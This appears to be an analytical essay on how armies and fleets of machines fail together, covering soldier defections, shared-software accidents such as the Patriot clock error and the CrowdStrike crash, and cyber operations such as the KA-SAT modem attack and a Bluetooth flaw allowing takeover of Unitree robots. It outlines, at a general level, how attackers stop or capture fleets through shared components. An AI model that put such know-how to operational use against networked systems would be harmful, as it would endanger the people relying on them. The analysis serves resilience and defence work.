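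Recent defections have been both fast and slow. In Madagascar, an army unit called CAPSAT joined anti-government protesters on 11 October 2025 and urged other soldiers to refuse orders to shoot. Three days later the military had taken power and the president had fled. In Sudan's civil war, which began in April 2023, commanders of the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group, have defected to the army at intervals. Abu Aqla Keikal, who led the group in Gezira state, did so in October 2024, and others were still changing sides in 2026. The Washington Institute reports suspicions that the defections could be a cover for infiltration, so intelligence officers have to check every returning fighter. That must slow any cascade, because a soldier thinking of changing sides can't be sure the other side will trust him.

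### Splitting the forces against one another

Rulers have long tried to keep their forces from turning on them together, often by counterbalancing one armed body with another. *Jumping on the Bandwagon* (Dworschak, 2020) cites research by Dahl and Lutscher which found that counterbalancing makes soldiers more likely to join an uprising. It breeds resentment and makes troops harder to supervise. Lutscher found more defections at low and high levels of counterbalancing than at a medium level.

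Neu (2021) describes the same trade-off from the army's side. When a dictator gives a presidential guard better funding and weapons than the army, and promotes officers for loyalty over ability, the army is less able to seize power but has more reason to abandon him, so it becomes more likely to defect than to attempt a coup.

Some invented numbers show why a ruler might accept this. Suppose that a united army has a 10% chance of turning against him in a crisis. If he splits it into three rival forces, and the resentment raises each one's chance to 20%, then

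- all three turn against him with a probability of 0.2³ = 0.8%, provided that they decide independently
- at least one turns against him with a probability of 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%.

A ruler who divides his security forces into three is much less likely to lose everything but much more likely to face a civil war, roughly as in Libya and Syria in 2011. The calculation also depends on the three forces ignoring one another. If one defects and the other two conclude from this that he is finished, he has taken on the extra resentment and gained very little.

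Dworschak argues that splitting a force does not by itself cause defections. Many states maintain parallel forces to do different jobs, which he calls differentiation. India, for example, has little reason to fear a coup, but it has large mechanised forces to deter Pakistan and other units to fight insurgents. Specialised troops tend to be better trained and equipped, so they have fewer grievances and a better chance of defeating an uprising. Soldiers dislike being on the losing side, so these troops are more likely to stay loyal. In his statistical analysis of uprisings, defection was less likely where differentiation was higher.

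In Tunisia before Ben Ali, the Interior Ministry had its own forces for handling unrest, and the army stepped in only when those forces could not cope. The army resented being ordered to help put down uprisings in 1978 and 1984, but there were no reports of insubordination.

The finding is persuasive but hard to apply to a particular country. Outsiders can count a state's armed forces, but they have to infer why it has them. A ruler may have both motives at once, and a force that begins as a specialist unit can become a palace guard.

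### Making soldiers behave alike

Commanders who doubt their men can also threaten to shoot those who run. *Fratricidal Coercion in Modern War* (Lyall and Zhukov, 2023) studies "blocking detachments", units that stand behind the front line to stop soldiers from fleeing. It cites an estimate that nearly a third of armies in conventional wars since 1800 have used some version of them. It also cites reports that Russia has used them in Ukraine.

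One argument is that coercion makes very different soldiers behave more alike, so that they do what they are told and little more. In this account, reluctant men stay and fight because they fear punishment, while enthusiastic men become more cautious because a regime that shoots its own troops may also punish them for exceeding their orders.

To test this, Lyall and Zhukov used Soviet personnel records to follow 1,048 divisions of the Red Army from 1941 to 1945. They measured coercion by the number of secret police officers attached to each division, on average ten. When that number doubled, the makeup of a division's recorded monthly losses changed:

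- The share of soldiers missing fell by 1.4 percentage points, the share taken prisoner by 0.2 and the share who deserted by 0.06.
- The share killed rose by 0.52 percentage points.

The share of soldiers who won medals for bravery fell by 0.34 points. In an average division, these changes amount to about two fewer missing men and three more deaths each month.

The study also compares two divisions that defended neighbouring positions outside Leningrad in October 1941. The 168th had 57 secret police officers and the 90th had one. That month's records list 3.7% of the 168th's men as prisoners, against 20.2% of the 90th's. Soviet commanders often listed prisoners as missing, so it is safer to combine the two categories, which gives 37% for the 168th and 54% for the 90th. The heavily policed 168th also had more dead (34% against 19%) and fewer medals (1.8% against 5%).

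Lyall and Zhukov caution that these results do not prove cause and effect. The secret police sent more officers to divisions whose men they distrusted, such as those with fewer ethnic Russians. But if those men were more inclined to run, the records would understate how much coercion kept them from running. The pattern was similar across 526 land battles from 1939 to 2011, in which armies that used blocking detachments had fewer missing soldiers and more casualties.

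Coercion appears to reduce everyday desertion, but it may make total collapse more likely. When soldiers fight for different reasons, such as conviction, friends or pay, some still have reason to continue after others lose theirs. Soldiers who fight mainly out of fear of the detachment behind them all depend on the same threat. Lehmann and Zhukov's finding about generals gives some support to this idea, since they attribute it to soldiers no longer believing that anyone will punish them. No study seems to have tested whether coerced armies break more suddenly than others.

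### How independently people fail

Units act least independently when deciding whether to refuse an order. Soldiers who might have to fire on a crowd want to know what the next regiment will do, and once they find out, they tend to do the same. Individuals such as General Xu sometimes refuse alone, but a ruler can replace them. The split in Libya suggests that distance and separate commands limit how far refusal spreads, although rulers also use this separation to secure obedience.

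The evidence supports a moderate link between one surrender and the next. A mass surrender makes later ones larger for a long time and even affects allied armies, but this effect can disappear if the enemy is known to mistreat prisoners. Battalions do not all fall together in most battles, but a commander who treated them as independent would badly underestimate the chance of losing all of them.

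Errors of judgement are the case that matters most for Scharre's argument, and here the evidence is thin. Tunisia shows that a great many people can believe the same false thing within hours. Wolf describes how crowds, foreign newspapers and members of the government all took Ben Ali's departure for a permanent escape, when he expected to be back soon. Their mistake then helped to make itself true. A second false story, that the army chief of staff had refused an order to fire on protesters, encouraged the crowds and caused confusion inside the regime. The general himself called it "a false rumor" in his testimony, as Grewal reports, because nobody had given him such an order. (Good Authority adds that most people think the army would have refused.)

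These mistakes spread because people relied on the same reports. The crews of the Patriot batteries in 2003 likewise shared a habit of trusting their system. But when each soldier has to judge by sight whether a man on a road is carrying a rifle or a rake, there is no sign in the record of mutinies and surrenders that thousands make the same mistake at the same moment, though nobody appears to have measured how strongly such errors correlate. Scharre's claim is most plausible for decisions of this kind, and least plausible when soldiers act on what they have heard about one another.

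## Accidents that stopped or misdirected whole fleets

Machines that share software have failed together several times without enemy action. The military cases come mostly from exercises and small formations, since no army has a large automated force yet. The biggest failures happened to office computers and driverless taxis, the nearest civilian equivalents of such a force.

| Event | What the units shared | Share lost | Time to lose it | Time to recover |
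|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot batteries, Iraq, 2003 | Software that identifies aircraft | Three incidents among about 60 batteries | 11 days | Upgrades came after the war |
| F-22 fighters, Pacific, 2007 | Flight software and a route | All eight in the formation | Practically at once | About two days |
| CrowdStrike update, July 2024 | Security software and its update channel | 8.5 million computers, under 1% of all Windows machines | 78 minutes | Six days for 97% |
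| US Navy drone boats, May 2025 | Autonomy software | More than a dozen of over 30 | Unknown | Overnight |
| US Navy drone boats, August 2025 | Starlink | Two dozen boats | At once | Almost an hour |
| Waymo taxis, San Francisco, December 2025 | Remote staff | Unknown, but the company suspended service in the whole city | A few hours | About a day |

### A link that every unit needs

In August 2025 the Navy was testing unmanned boats off California when Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, failed worldwide. Two dozen boats lost communications and drifted for almost an hour, according to Military Times' *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal Navy documents. Link failures tend to end as suddenly as they start, because the boats themselves don't need repair.

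A software fault can shut down all of Starlink at once, while an enemy would have to destroy a great many of its nearly 10,000 satellites to do the same. In July 2025 an outage cut off Ukrainian units for about two and a half hours, and SpaceX blamed the software that runs its core network. The cause of the August outage is less clear.

A link can also fail because too many units use it at once. During tests in April 2025, Starlink struggled to carry the data needed to control several boats and flying drones at the same time. A Navy safety report said that relying on Starlink had "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load", and also faulted radios and a network system from two other companies. Suppose a link carries 100 megabits a second and each boat needs six. Sixteen boats can share the link, but a seventeenth degrades the connection for all of them, a problem that testing one boat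 at a time would not reveal.

The shared link can even be a group of people. On 20 December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo's driverless taxis began stopping at junctions. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm before they drive on. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

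A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 taxis share 20 remote workers, who each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day each taxi sends one request an hour, or about 17 a minute across the fleet, and nobody waits long. In a blackout each taxi has to stop and wait for an answer after every five minutes of driving. The workers can still release only 40 taxis a minute, so at any moment 200 are moving and the other 800 are stopped in the road, even though they have no mechanical faults.

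Other robotaxi fleets have stalled because of simpler faults. In 2022, nearly 60 cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, lost contact with a company server over 90 minutes. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in traffic in Wuhan, some with passengers inside, and the police blamed a system failure.

Bryan Clark, an expert on autonomous warfare at the Hudson Institute, told Reuters that Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage because it is cheap and available almost everywhere. This is reasonable for boats that support a human navy, but it would be much harder to defend for a force that could do nothing without the link.

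The owner of a communications link can also withdraw it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Elon Musk had switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops while they were trying to retake territory. PBS News' *How Starlink disruptions affected Ukraine’s battlefield operations* (2026) reports that Starshield, the Pentagon-funded network that SpaceX operates, was partially disabled in October 2026, which hampered communications within the Ukrainian military. The cause of that episode is unclear, so it should not be counted as an accident.

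### A trigger that every unit meets

In February 2007, F-22s flying from Hawaii to Okinawa lost their navigation and fuel systems and some of their communications when they crossed the international date line. Restarting the computers did not help. The pilots followed their tankers back to Hawaii in good weather, and engineers had a fix ready in about two days. Other F-22s presumably had the same flaw but did not fail because they were not flying west across the Pacific that day.

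A trigger can also be an amount of time. In 2015 the Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines about the Boeing 787, which has four main control units for its electrical generators. A counter in each unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and shut the unit down. If a crew had switched on all four together, all four would shut down together, and the aircraft would lose its main electrical supply even in the middle of a flight. The number suggests a counter that ticks a hundred times a second and has room for 2³¹ ticks, because

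2³¹ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 248.6 days

The flaw came to light in a laboratory, and airlines could avoid it by switching the power off and on again in time.

A Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia had a similar flaw in 1991, and nobody restarted it. Its computer counted time in tenths of a second, and one tenth has no exact value in binary, so each tick added an error of about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds. A missile flying at two kilometres a second travels nearly 700 metres in that time, so the radar searched the wrong part of the sky. An Iraqi Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran and killed 28 soldiers, more than a third of the Americans killed in the war, as Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* recounts.

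Batteries that start at different times lose accuracy at different times. But if an army switched on all its batteries on the first day of a war and kept them running, within the same week they would all become too inaccurate to track targets. Restarting a few each day would prevent this and take almost no effort, but only if somebody knew about the flaw.

When a shared fault is rarely triggered, it can cause separate incidents over several days, as it did with the Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq War. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, though no one was hurt. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Ding notes that these incidents made up a quarter of the Patriot's 12 engagements in the war.

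The Patriot was poor at interpreting the signals that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves, and it could misclassify an aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. In the F/A-18's case, several Patriot radars close together had tracked the same aircraft, and their pulses combined to produce "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles that did not exist. Like the overloaded Starlink connection, this fault appears only when units work near one another.

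About 60 American and allied batteries took part in the war. Most never fired on friendly forces, because the dangerous combination of circumstances arose at one battery at a time. Even so, the 11 days between the first and last incidents were too short to repair the software.

### An update that reaches every machine

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a file that described new kinds of attack. Computers that loaded it crashed. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call lines failed in several American states.

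CrowdStrike's investigation found that the crash occurred because the new file relied on 21 pieces of information, but the program on the computer supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the 21st, it tried to access memory it was not allowed to use. Because CrowdStrike's program runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole machine instead of just one program, as it would have in an ordinary application.

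Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, and many did as a precaution. That choice did not cover the files describing attacks, which CrowdStrike sent to all customers immediately to protect them against new threats within minutes. Customers who had delayed program updates therefore received the faulty file at the same time as everyone else. Machines that were switched off during those 78 minutes were unaffected, as were Macs and Linux computers.

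CrowdStrike had sent out the faulty file over the network, but it could not repair most of the affected computers that way because they crashed each time they started, usually before they could download the corrected file. A technician had to start each computer in a special mode, find the faulty file and delete it. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also had to type in a 48-digit key. The company said that 97% of the affected Windows installations were back online by 25 July.

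An army with the same problem would need a lot of technicians. If 10,000 drones each took 15 minutes to repair, the work would take 2,500 hours. With 20 technicians working at all times, it would take a little over five days. This assumes they could reach the drones, which might be difficult if some had come down in the field.

The CrowdStrike failure disabled far more machines than any of the military cases, partly because the update itself triggered the failure and reached computers wherever they were. The F-22s' software failed only when the aircraft reached the International Date Line.

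### Whether it is safe to stop

Engineers try to design machines that go into a harmless state when something goes wrong, which for a driverless car or boat usually means stopping. In May 2025 the Navy was launching and recovering more than 30 drone boats off California when more than a dozen of them rejected their inputs and idled as a fail-safe. The boats relied on Lattice, software made by the defence company Anduril.

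The story comes from a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report by Shelby Holliday and colleagues. *"Fake It till You Make It," Huh?* (2025), a blog post hostile to the company, quotes the report at length. The shortened version in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* suggests that 30 boats stopped, but the fuller text supports a loss of perhaps 40%. It is unclear why the other boats kept going.

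The idle boats became a hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and crews towed them to shore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. Four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software's configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports Anduril's response that the failures covered in the press were a "tiny fraction" of its thousands of tests. That may be true, but a low rate of failed tests is little guide to how many boats stop when a test fails.

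Two months later, a drone boat stalled in another Navy test. While officials were trying to fix the software, a drone boat from a rival company ran into it, shot over its deck and landed in the water on the other side (TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China* describes the videos). Stopping kept the first boat from running into anything, but a boat that was still moving could hit it.

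A rule to keep away from obstacles can be just as dangerous. In June 2025 an operator on a dock mistakenly sent a command that unlocked a drone boat's autonomy mode while another vessel was towing it to sea. The software required the boat to stay 80 metres from every other object, but it was tied to the towboat. It sped off and capsized the towboat, throwing the captain into the water, then turned back towards him. Another captain steered his own boat between them. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an excerpt from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, says the whole episode lasted three minutes. Only one boat was involved, but an update that unlocked autonomy mode on every boat under tow would have multiplied the accident.

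Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on where the machines are and how many of them stop. One taxi stopped at a junction is a nuisance, but hundreds can block fire engines. An F-22 in flight cannot stop. A guard robot that freezes won't hurt anyone by moving, but it leaves the gate unguarded.

### What staged rollout catches

The standard precaution against a bad update is a staged rollout. The owner installs the update on perhaps 1% of the fleet, waits, and checks that these units still report in and behave normally. If they do, the owner extends the update to 10%, and then to the whole fleet. If they don't, the owner stops the rollout and restores the old version.

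A staged release would have greatly limited the damage from the CrowdStrike file, which crashed computers within minutes. If the company had sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing these files in stages.

It works much less well against faults that take time to appear. If a fault strikes each unit with probability p per day, and n units try out the update for t days, the chance of seeing it at least once is

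1 − (1 − p)^(n × t)

If 10 drones from a fleet of 1,000 try an update for a week, the trial covers 70 drone-days of use. A fault that strikes a drone once in 50 days on average has a 76% chance of appearing in the trial. A fault that strikes once in 10,000 days has only a 0.7% chance, but it would then take down about one drone in the full fleet every ten days, and the owner could learn from the early losses.

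The formula assumes that faults occur independently in each unit. A date bug causes no failures on ordinary days and then affects every unit at once, so the ten drones would complete their week without trouble. Drones with a flaw that only heavy jamming triggers would also pass a peacetime trial. An AI model that recognises targets might likewise work well for months and then misidentify them when it first snows.

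CrowdStrike's software contained a hidden flaw. The program that supplied 20 pieces of information instead of 21 had been on customers' machines since February 2024. Several files of the same type had worked because none of them used the 21st piece. A customer who had tested the program carefully for five months would not have found the flaw.

A staged rollout also misses faults caused by the size of the fleet, because its first stage is deliberately small. A test with ten boats on a satellite link would not have shown that the link could not support seventeen.

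Engineers can find some of these faults by other means if somebody has thought of the trigger. They can set the clocks of a few machines forward to next year, or keep one machine running longer than any other in the fleet so that it reaches an overflow first. Commanders can send aircraft across the date line in pairs, several hours apart.

Staging also delays an update for all but the first units, which is dangerous if the update closes a security hole that attackers are already using. An owner who expects attacks more often than bad updates may sensibly choose speed, as CrowdStrike did.

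### Why armies field flaws they know about

People who worked with these machines knew about several of the flaws before anyone died. Specialists had found the Patriot's clock error and written a patch before the Scud hit Dhahran, but they hadn't made it a priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The trouble identifying friendly aircraft had come up in training before 2003. A Defense Science Board task force, which advised the Pentagon, wrote in 2005 that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a fix.

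Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, traces the problem to how armed forces buy software. They traditionally follow a "waterfall" model, in which officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. One study of military aviation mishaps found that 70 to 90% of the decisions that matter for safety are made at the concept stage, before any soldier has used the system.

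Designers who don't know how crews will use a system fail to foresee, for example, that a computer will run for 100 hours, and they build confusing controls. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, recalled an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface because it had already spent the money. When testers find a flaw, the contractor may leave it for operators to work around. In the 2003 Tornado case, the Patriot crew had about a minute to do that.

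Early design decisions can stay in a weapon for decades. In 1985, 18 years before the shootdowns, Raytheon won the contract to modernise the Patriot's software.

The people best placed to change the process have little reason to. Established contractors might lose business to more flexible competitors, and senior procurement officials built their careers on the waterfall method. Accident investigations rarely put pressure on either group. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after its crew misread the climbing aircraft as descending. In the 1970s, an engineer at RCA, which built the ship's combat system, had argued unsuccessfully for a display that showed how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy's 153-page report refers to the captain more than 70 times but does not mention RCA.

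Two older theories explain such accidents differently. In one, accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts react quickly to each other. In the other, well-trained organisations with a strong safety culture can prevent them. Ding accepts that both explain part of the record. The ghost tracks, for instance, were hard to foresee, and the Patriot crews were inexperienced. But neither theory explains why a flaw remained after people had reported it.

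Ding recommends developing software in short cycles with the people who use it. He cites Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit whose planning tool scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The tool began to fail under the load as the operation grew towards its total of 2,627 flights, and users at the air operations centre helped the team make several fixes within 12 hours. This example covers only one mission, all of Ding's cases are American, and he doubts that the method suits nuclear command and control.

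Short update cycles have a further drawback in a homogeneous force, since every update is another chance to break all the units at once. A supplier that releases daily has 365 chances a year to repeat CrowdStrike's mistake, compared with one for a supplier that releases annually. Frequent updates make staged rollout more necessary and leave less time for each stage.

The Navy's drone boats are an early example of the faster method. Anduril has written of its own products that "We do fail … a lot", and the boats failed repeatedly in 2025. But they failed in tests, without live ammunition, and sailors complained while the design could still change. After a boat ran away in June, engineers added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats clearly display which mode they were in. According to Isegoria, the rival companies were also to start sharing safety lessons. But the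 program was under pressure to deliver thousands of drones by August, which left little time to find other faults the boats shared.

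## Cyber operations against an enemy's networked forces

Unlike an accident, an attack can be timed, and the attacker can search for the server or router that the most units depend on. States have reportedly attacked each other's forces this way several times since 2007. In the publicly known cases, they interrupted networks that a force relied on, mostly for hours or days and mostly to help aircraft or troops get through. No state is known to have taken command of another's fleet.

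Parts of this record are weak because officials on the attacking side usually speak anonymously, if at all, and the victims have reasons to play down their losses or to blame sabotage for their own failures.

### One management network, tens of thousands of modems

The best-documented case is the attack on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband service that the American company Viasat sold across Europe. Its users included Ukrainian army and police units. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), some modems in Ukraine began flooding the network with traffic at about 03:02 UTC on 24 February 2022, roughly when the Russian invasion began. This made it hard for other modems to stay connected. At about 04:15, modems across much of Europe began dropping off the network. Large numbers dropped off over the next 45 minutes and did not try to reconnect.

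The attackers had entered through a misconfigured VPN appliance, a device meant to let only authorised people into a company's internal network from outside. From there they reached the part of the network that staff used to run the modems, and sent a great many modems management commands at once, which overwrote data the modems needed to get online. Aerospace America compared the company's account with investigations by a Johns Hopkins University group and by the security researcher Ruben Santamarta, and found that all three agree about the VPN appliance.

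Viasat found no sign that anyone had tampered with its modem software or update process. The modems accepted the commands because they were legitimate and came from the expected source, so the shared weakness was in the system that sent them.

The damage did not spread beyond the consumer part of the network, which Skylogic, a subsidiary of the satellite operator Eutelsat, ran on Viasat's behalf. Viasat managed its government customers directly, and they stayed online even though they used the same satellite.

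Repairs took far longer than the attack. The network was largely stable within hours, and a factory reset could restore a modem. But many modems could not download a fix, so Viasat sent out new ones. By 30 March, five weeks after the attack, it had shipped nearly 30,000 and was still sending more. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost its remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines, although they kept generating electricity.

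The extent of the harm to Ukrainian command is disputed, partly because of one official's remark. Steinbrecher, in *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, cites a Reuters report from March 2022 in which the Ukrainian official Victor Zhora spoke of a "huge loss in communications". That September, Zhora told the journalist Kim Zetter that people had misunderstood him, and that the army mainly used landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup. His later account fits the fact that Ukraine went on directing its defence, though an official in wartime might want to play down a weakness. Units that had only a KA-SAT modem may have fared much worse, and there seems to be no public count of them.

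The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia in May 2022.

### The servers behind a drone fleet

The target of an attack in July 2025 more closely resembled a fleet of armed machines. Russian troops use large numbers of consumer quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI. A volunteer group called Russian Hackers for the Front supplies replacement firmware, the drone's basic software, called "1001". It removes limits on height and distance, hides the drone from some detectors and lets it fly without GPS.

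The group does not publish the firmware. Service centres install it from special laptops, called terminals, that receive updates from the group's servers. This seems meant to keep the software away from Ukrainians, but it also makes every centre depend on the same servers.

Shakirov reports in *Hackers Disrupt Russia's Drone Weaponization Network* that the attackers got into the servers, displayed a false message on the terminals and turned the servers off. The developers then told hundreds of service centres to stop using their terminals, in case the intruders could still reach them. They said they had checked the firmware installed in the week before the attack and found no changes. The developers are the only source for this, and they had a strong reason to reassure their users.

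The group claimed to have converted 250,000 drones by the end of May. Some analysts doubt its figures, which nobody can verify. Taking them at face value, Shakirov estimates that the centres were converting about 560 drones a day that spring. A week's pause would have delayed about 3,900 drones, or 1.6% of the claimed total, while drones that already had the firmware kept flying. The percentage understates how much the delay would matter, because small drones do not last long at the front and units need a steady supply. But other firmware was available, and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, later described the disruption as brief.

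Nobody claimed the attack. Shakirov thinks it is reasonable to suspect Ukrainian intelligence, which had taken credit for disrupting a similar Russian firmware project in February 2024. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* calls the developers' public admission rare, so similar attacks may have gone unreported.

### Air defences that did not fire

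Air defences are an obvious target because many missile batteries rely on the same radars and communications. They are also the case where the effect of a cyber operation is hardest to judge, since an air force normally jams, deceives and bombs the defences at the same time.

On 6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a nuclear reactor. The trade magazine Aviation Week reported that Israel attacked one radar site with jamming and bombs, and that the whole Syrian radar system then went off the air for a time. Its sources suspected that Israel had broken into the network with a technique like Suter, an American program for viewing enemy radar data and sometimes taking control of the radars. Others suggested a hidden off-switch in the radars' chips. Israel acknowledged the raid in 2018 but has not explained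 how its aircraft got past the radars, so the suspected hacking remains unconfirmed.

There is better evidence of a cyber operation supporting the American strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. At the time, DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command supports strikes on Iran’s nuclear facilities* (2025) reported only that Cyber Command, the US military's hacking arm, had played some part. Several US officials later gave more detail in The Record's *US used cyber weapons to disrupt Iranian air defenses during 2025 strikes*. They said the operators had attacked a single point on a military network connected to the sites, perhaps a router or a server, which was easier than breaking into the fortified sites. According to the officials, this helped prevent Iran from launching missiles at the American aircraft.

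This is the clearest claim so far that an attacker disabled armed units through something they shared. But the officials spoke anonymously and would not name the device. The bombers were stealth aircraft, and Israel had been destroying Iranian air defences for more than a week, so many of the batteries might not have fired anyway.

It is even harder to tell how much cyberattacks contributed to the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. US officials told The New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power in Caracas and disrupted air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. But Brumfield, in *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*, points to videos and photographs of physical damage at at least three substations. Airwars (2026) reproduces a statement by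 Venezuela's power company that an attack had "severely damaged" two of them. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* notes that American aircraft may have jammed the radars. Hacking, jamming and explosives could each account for part of what happened.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the top US military officer, said publicly that cyber operations had left Iran "without the ability to see, coordinate or respond effectively" (Matishak, *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*). Iran still fired missiles at Israel and at American bases in the Gulf, so either the disruption was partial or the missile units could act without the affected networks.

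Iranian state media claimed that equipment from Cisco, Juniper, Fortinet and MikroTik rebooted or went offline during the attack on Isfahan, even though Iran had already cut itself off from the global internet, and blamed hidden back doors (Tom's Hardware, *Iran claims US exploited networking equipment backdoors during strikes*). No one has independently confirmed that the failures occurred. If they did, a power failure or an intruder already inside the network seems more likely than matching back doors in four companies' products.

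### One captured drone and thousands of pagers

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost intact RQ-170, an American stealth drone that had been flying from Afghanistan. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that his colleagues had jammed its control link, which put it on autopilot, and then sent it false GPS signals indicating that it was at its home base, so it landed in Iran. US officials blamed a malfunction.

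The GPS story has a serious weakness, since military GPS signals are encrypted, which makes them hard to fake. In its favour, a University of Texas team misled a small civilian drone with false signals in 2012, though that drone relied on unencrypted ones. Whichever side is right, Iran got one RQ-170, and nobody has reported that it captured another in the same way.

A single captured machine can endanger the rest, because its captors can study it for flaws that every copy shares. Panter and Falcone (2022), in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*, also warn that an enemy who seizes a broken-down uncrewed ship could use it to get into the fleet's networks.

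An attack on identical devices does not need a software flaw. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers that Hezbollah had given its members exploded across Lebanon and Syria, and its walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The explosions killed dozens of people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israeli intelligence had arranged for the devices to be made with explosives inside, which neither a software update nor a code review would have found. Hezbollah had adopted pagers because it thought mobile phones were too easy to track, and it bought thousands of the same model through one supplier.

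| Operation | Outcome | Share affected | Duration | Military effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syrian air defences, 2007 | Stoppage, reportedly | Possibly the whole radar network | Part of one night | Israeli aircraft came and went safely | Unnamed sources |
| RQ-170, 2011 | Capture of one drone, possibly after a malfunction | One aircraft | Permanent | Iran studied and copied it | Loss confirmed, method disputed |
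| KA-SAT modems, 2022 | Stoppage | Most active modems in Ukraine, and many elsewhere | 45 minutes to lose, weeks to replace | Disputed, probably limited by other links | Confirmed by Viasat |
| Hezbollah's pagers and radios, 2024 | Devices injured their owners | Thousands | Permanent | Severe | Confirmed |
| Iranian air defences, June 2025 | Stoppage, reportedly | Unknown | Probably hours at most | Helped to protect American aircraft | Unnamed US officials |
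| "1001" firmware, July 2025 | Stoppage of the supply system | Hundreds of service centres; drones in use unaffected | Apparently brief | Unclear | Developers' statement |
| Venezuelan power and radars, January 2026 | Stoppage | Parts of Caracas; radars unknown | Hours or longer | Helped a raid to succeed | Mixed with physical attack |
| Iranian communications and sensors, 2026 | Partial stoppage | Unknown | Hours to days | Helped a surprise attack; Iran still returned fire | General Caine's statement |

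### Why stoppage is common and capture rare

A whole force, like a single drone, is easier to stop than to command. An attacker can stop it by breaking any essential component, whereas taking command usually requires compromising particular ones. One of the officials in The Record's account of the Iranian operation described military systems generally as complex series of parts that all have to work.

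An attacker can be far more likely to stop a force than to take command of it. Suppose a force depends on ten components, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of breaking into each. The chance of breaking into at least one, which is enough to stop the force, is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If taking command requires breaking into three particular components, the chance is 0.1³, or one in 1,000.

Owners also stop their own machines when they suspect that someone else might control them. The attackers turned off the "1001" servers, but the developers themselves ordered the service centres to stop using the terminals. A commander who finds an intruder in an armed fleet's network would probably ground the fleet before knowing what the intruder can do. An attempt to capture a fleet can therefore stop it instead, and in some cases the attacker would only need to make capture look possible.

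An attacker who is about to send bombers also has little need to capture the enemy's systems, because the aircraft can bomb their targets if the radars are blind for half an hour.

Capture is nevertheless technically possible in machines that police have already tried out. In 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby on its own. *CVE-2025-35027*, the entry on the vulnerability from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, lists two humanoid and two four-legged models and rates the flaw's severity as high.

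One of the researchers, Andreas Makris, said Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing a single Unitree Go2, a four-legged model. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, he says his team tried to warn the force before publishing but got no answer. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* reports that the trial covered sieges, hostage negotiations and searches of dangerous buildings. There is no report that anyone attacked the robot.

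Because Bluetooth has a short range, this kind of attack spreads only between robots that are near one another. Robots patrolling separate towns would be fairly safe, but robots stored together in a depot would not. If each infected robot infected one more every minute, the infection could spread from one robot to a whole depot of 1,000 in about ten minutes. Storing the robots in several buildings would slow the spread, although each robot would still have the flaw.

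### Why the effects are brief

Most of these operations lasted only hours or days, partly because defenders switch to something else, as Ukraine's army did with landlines, or cut the connection the attacker depends on. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) reports that the best period for hacking ended about four hours into the attack, when Iran imposed a nationwide internet blackout. The government usually does this to control its own citizens, so the hacking may not have been the main reason. But Uren suspects a general limit, because a victim who suffers badly enough will take drastic measures.

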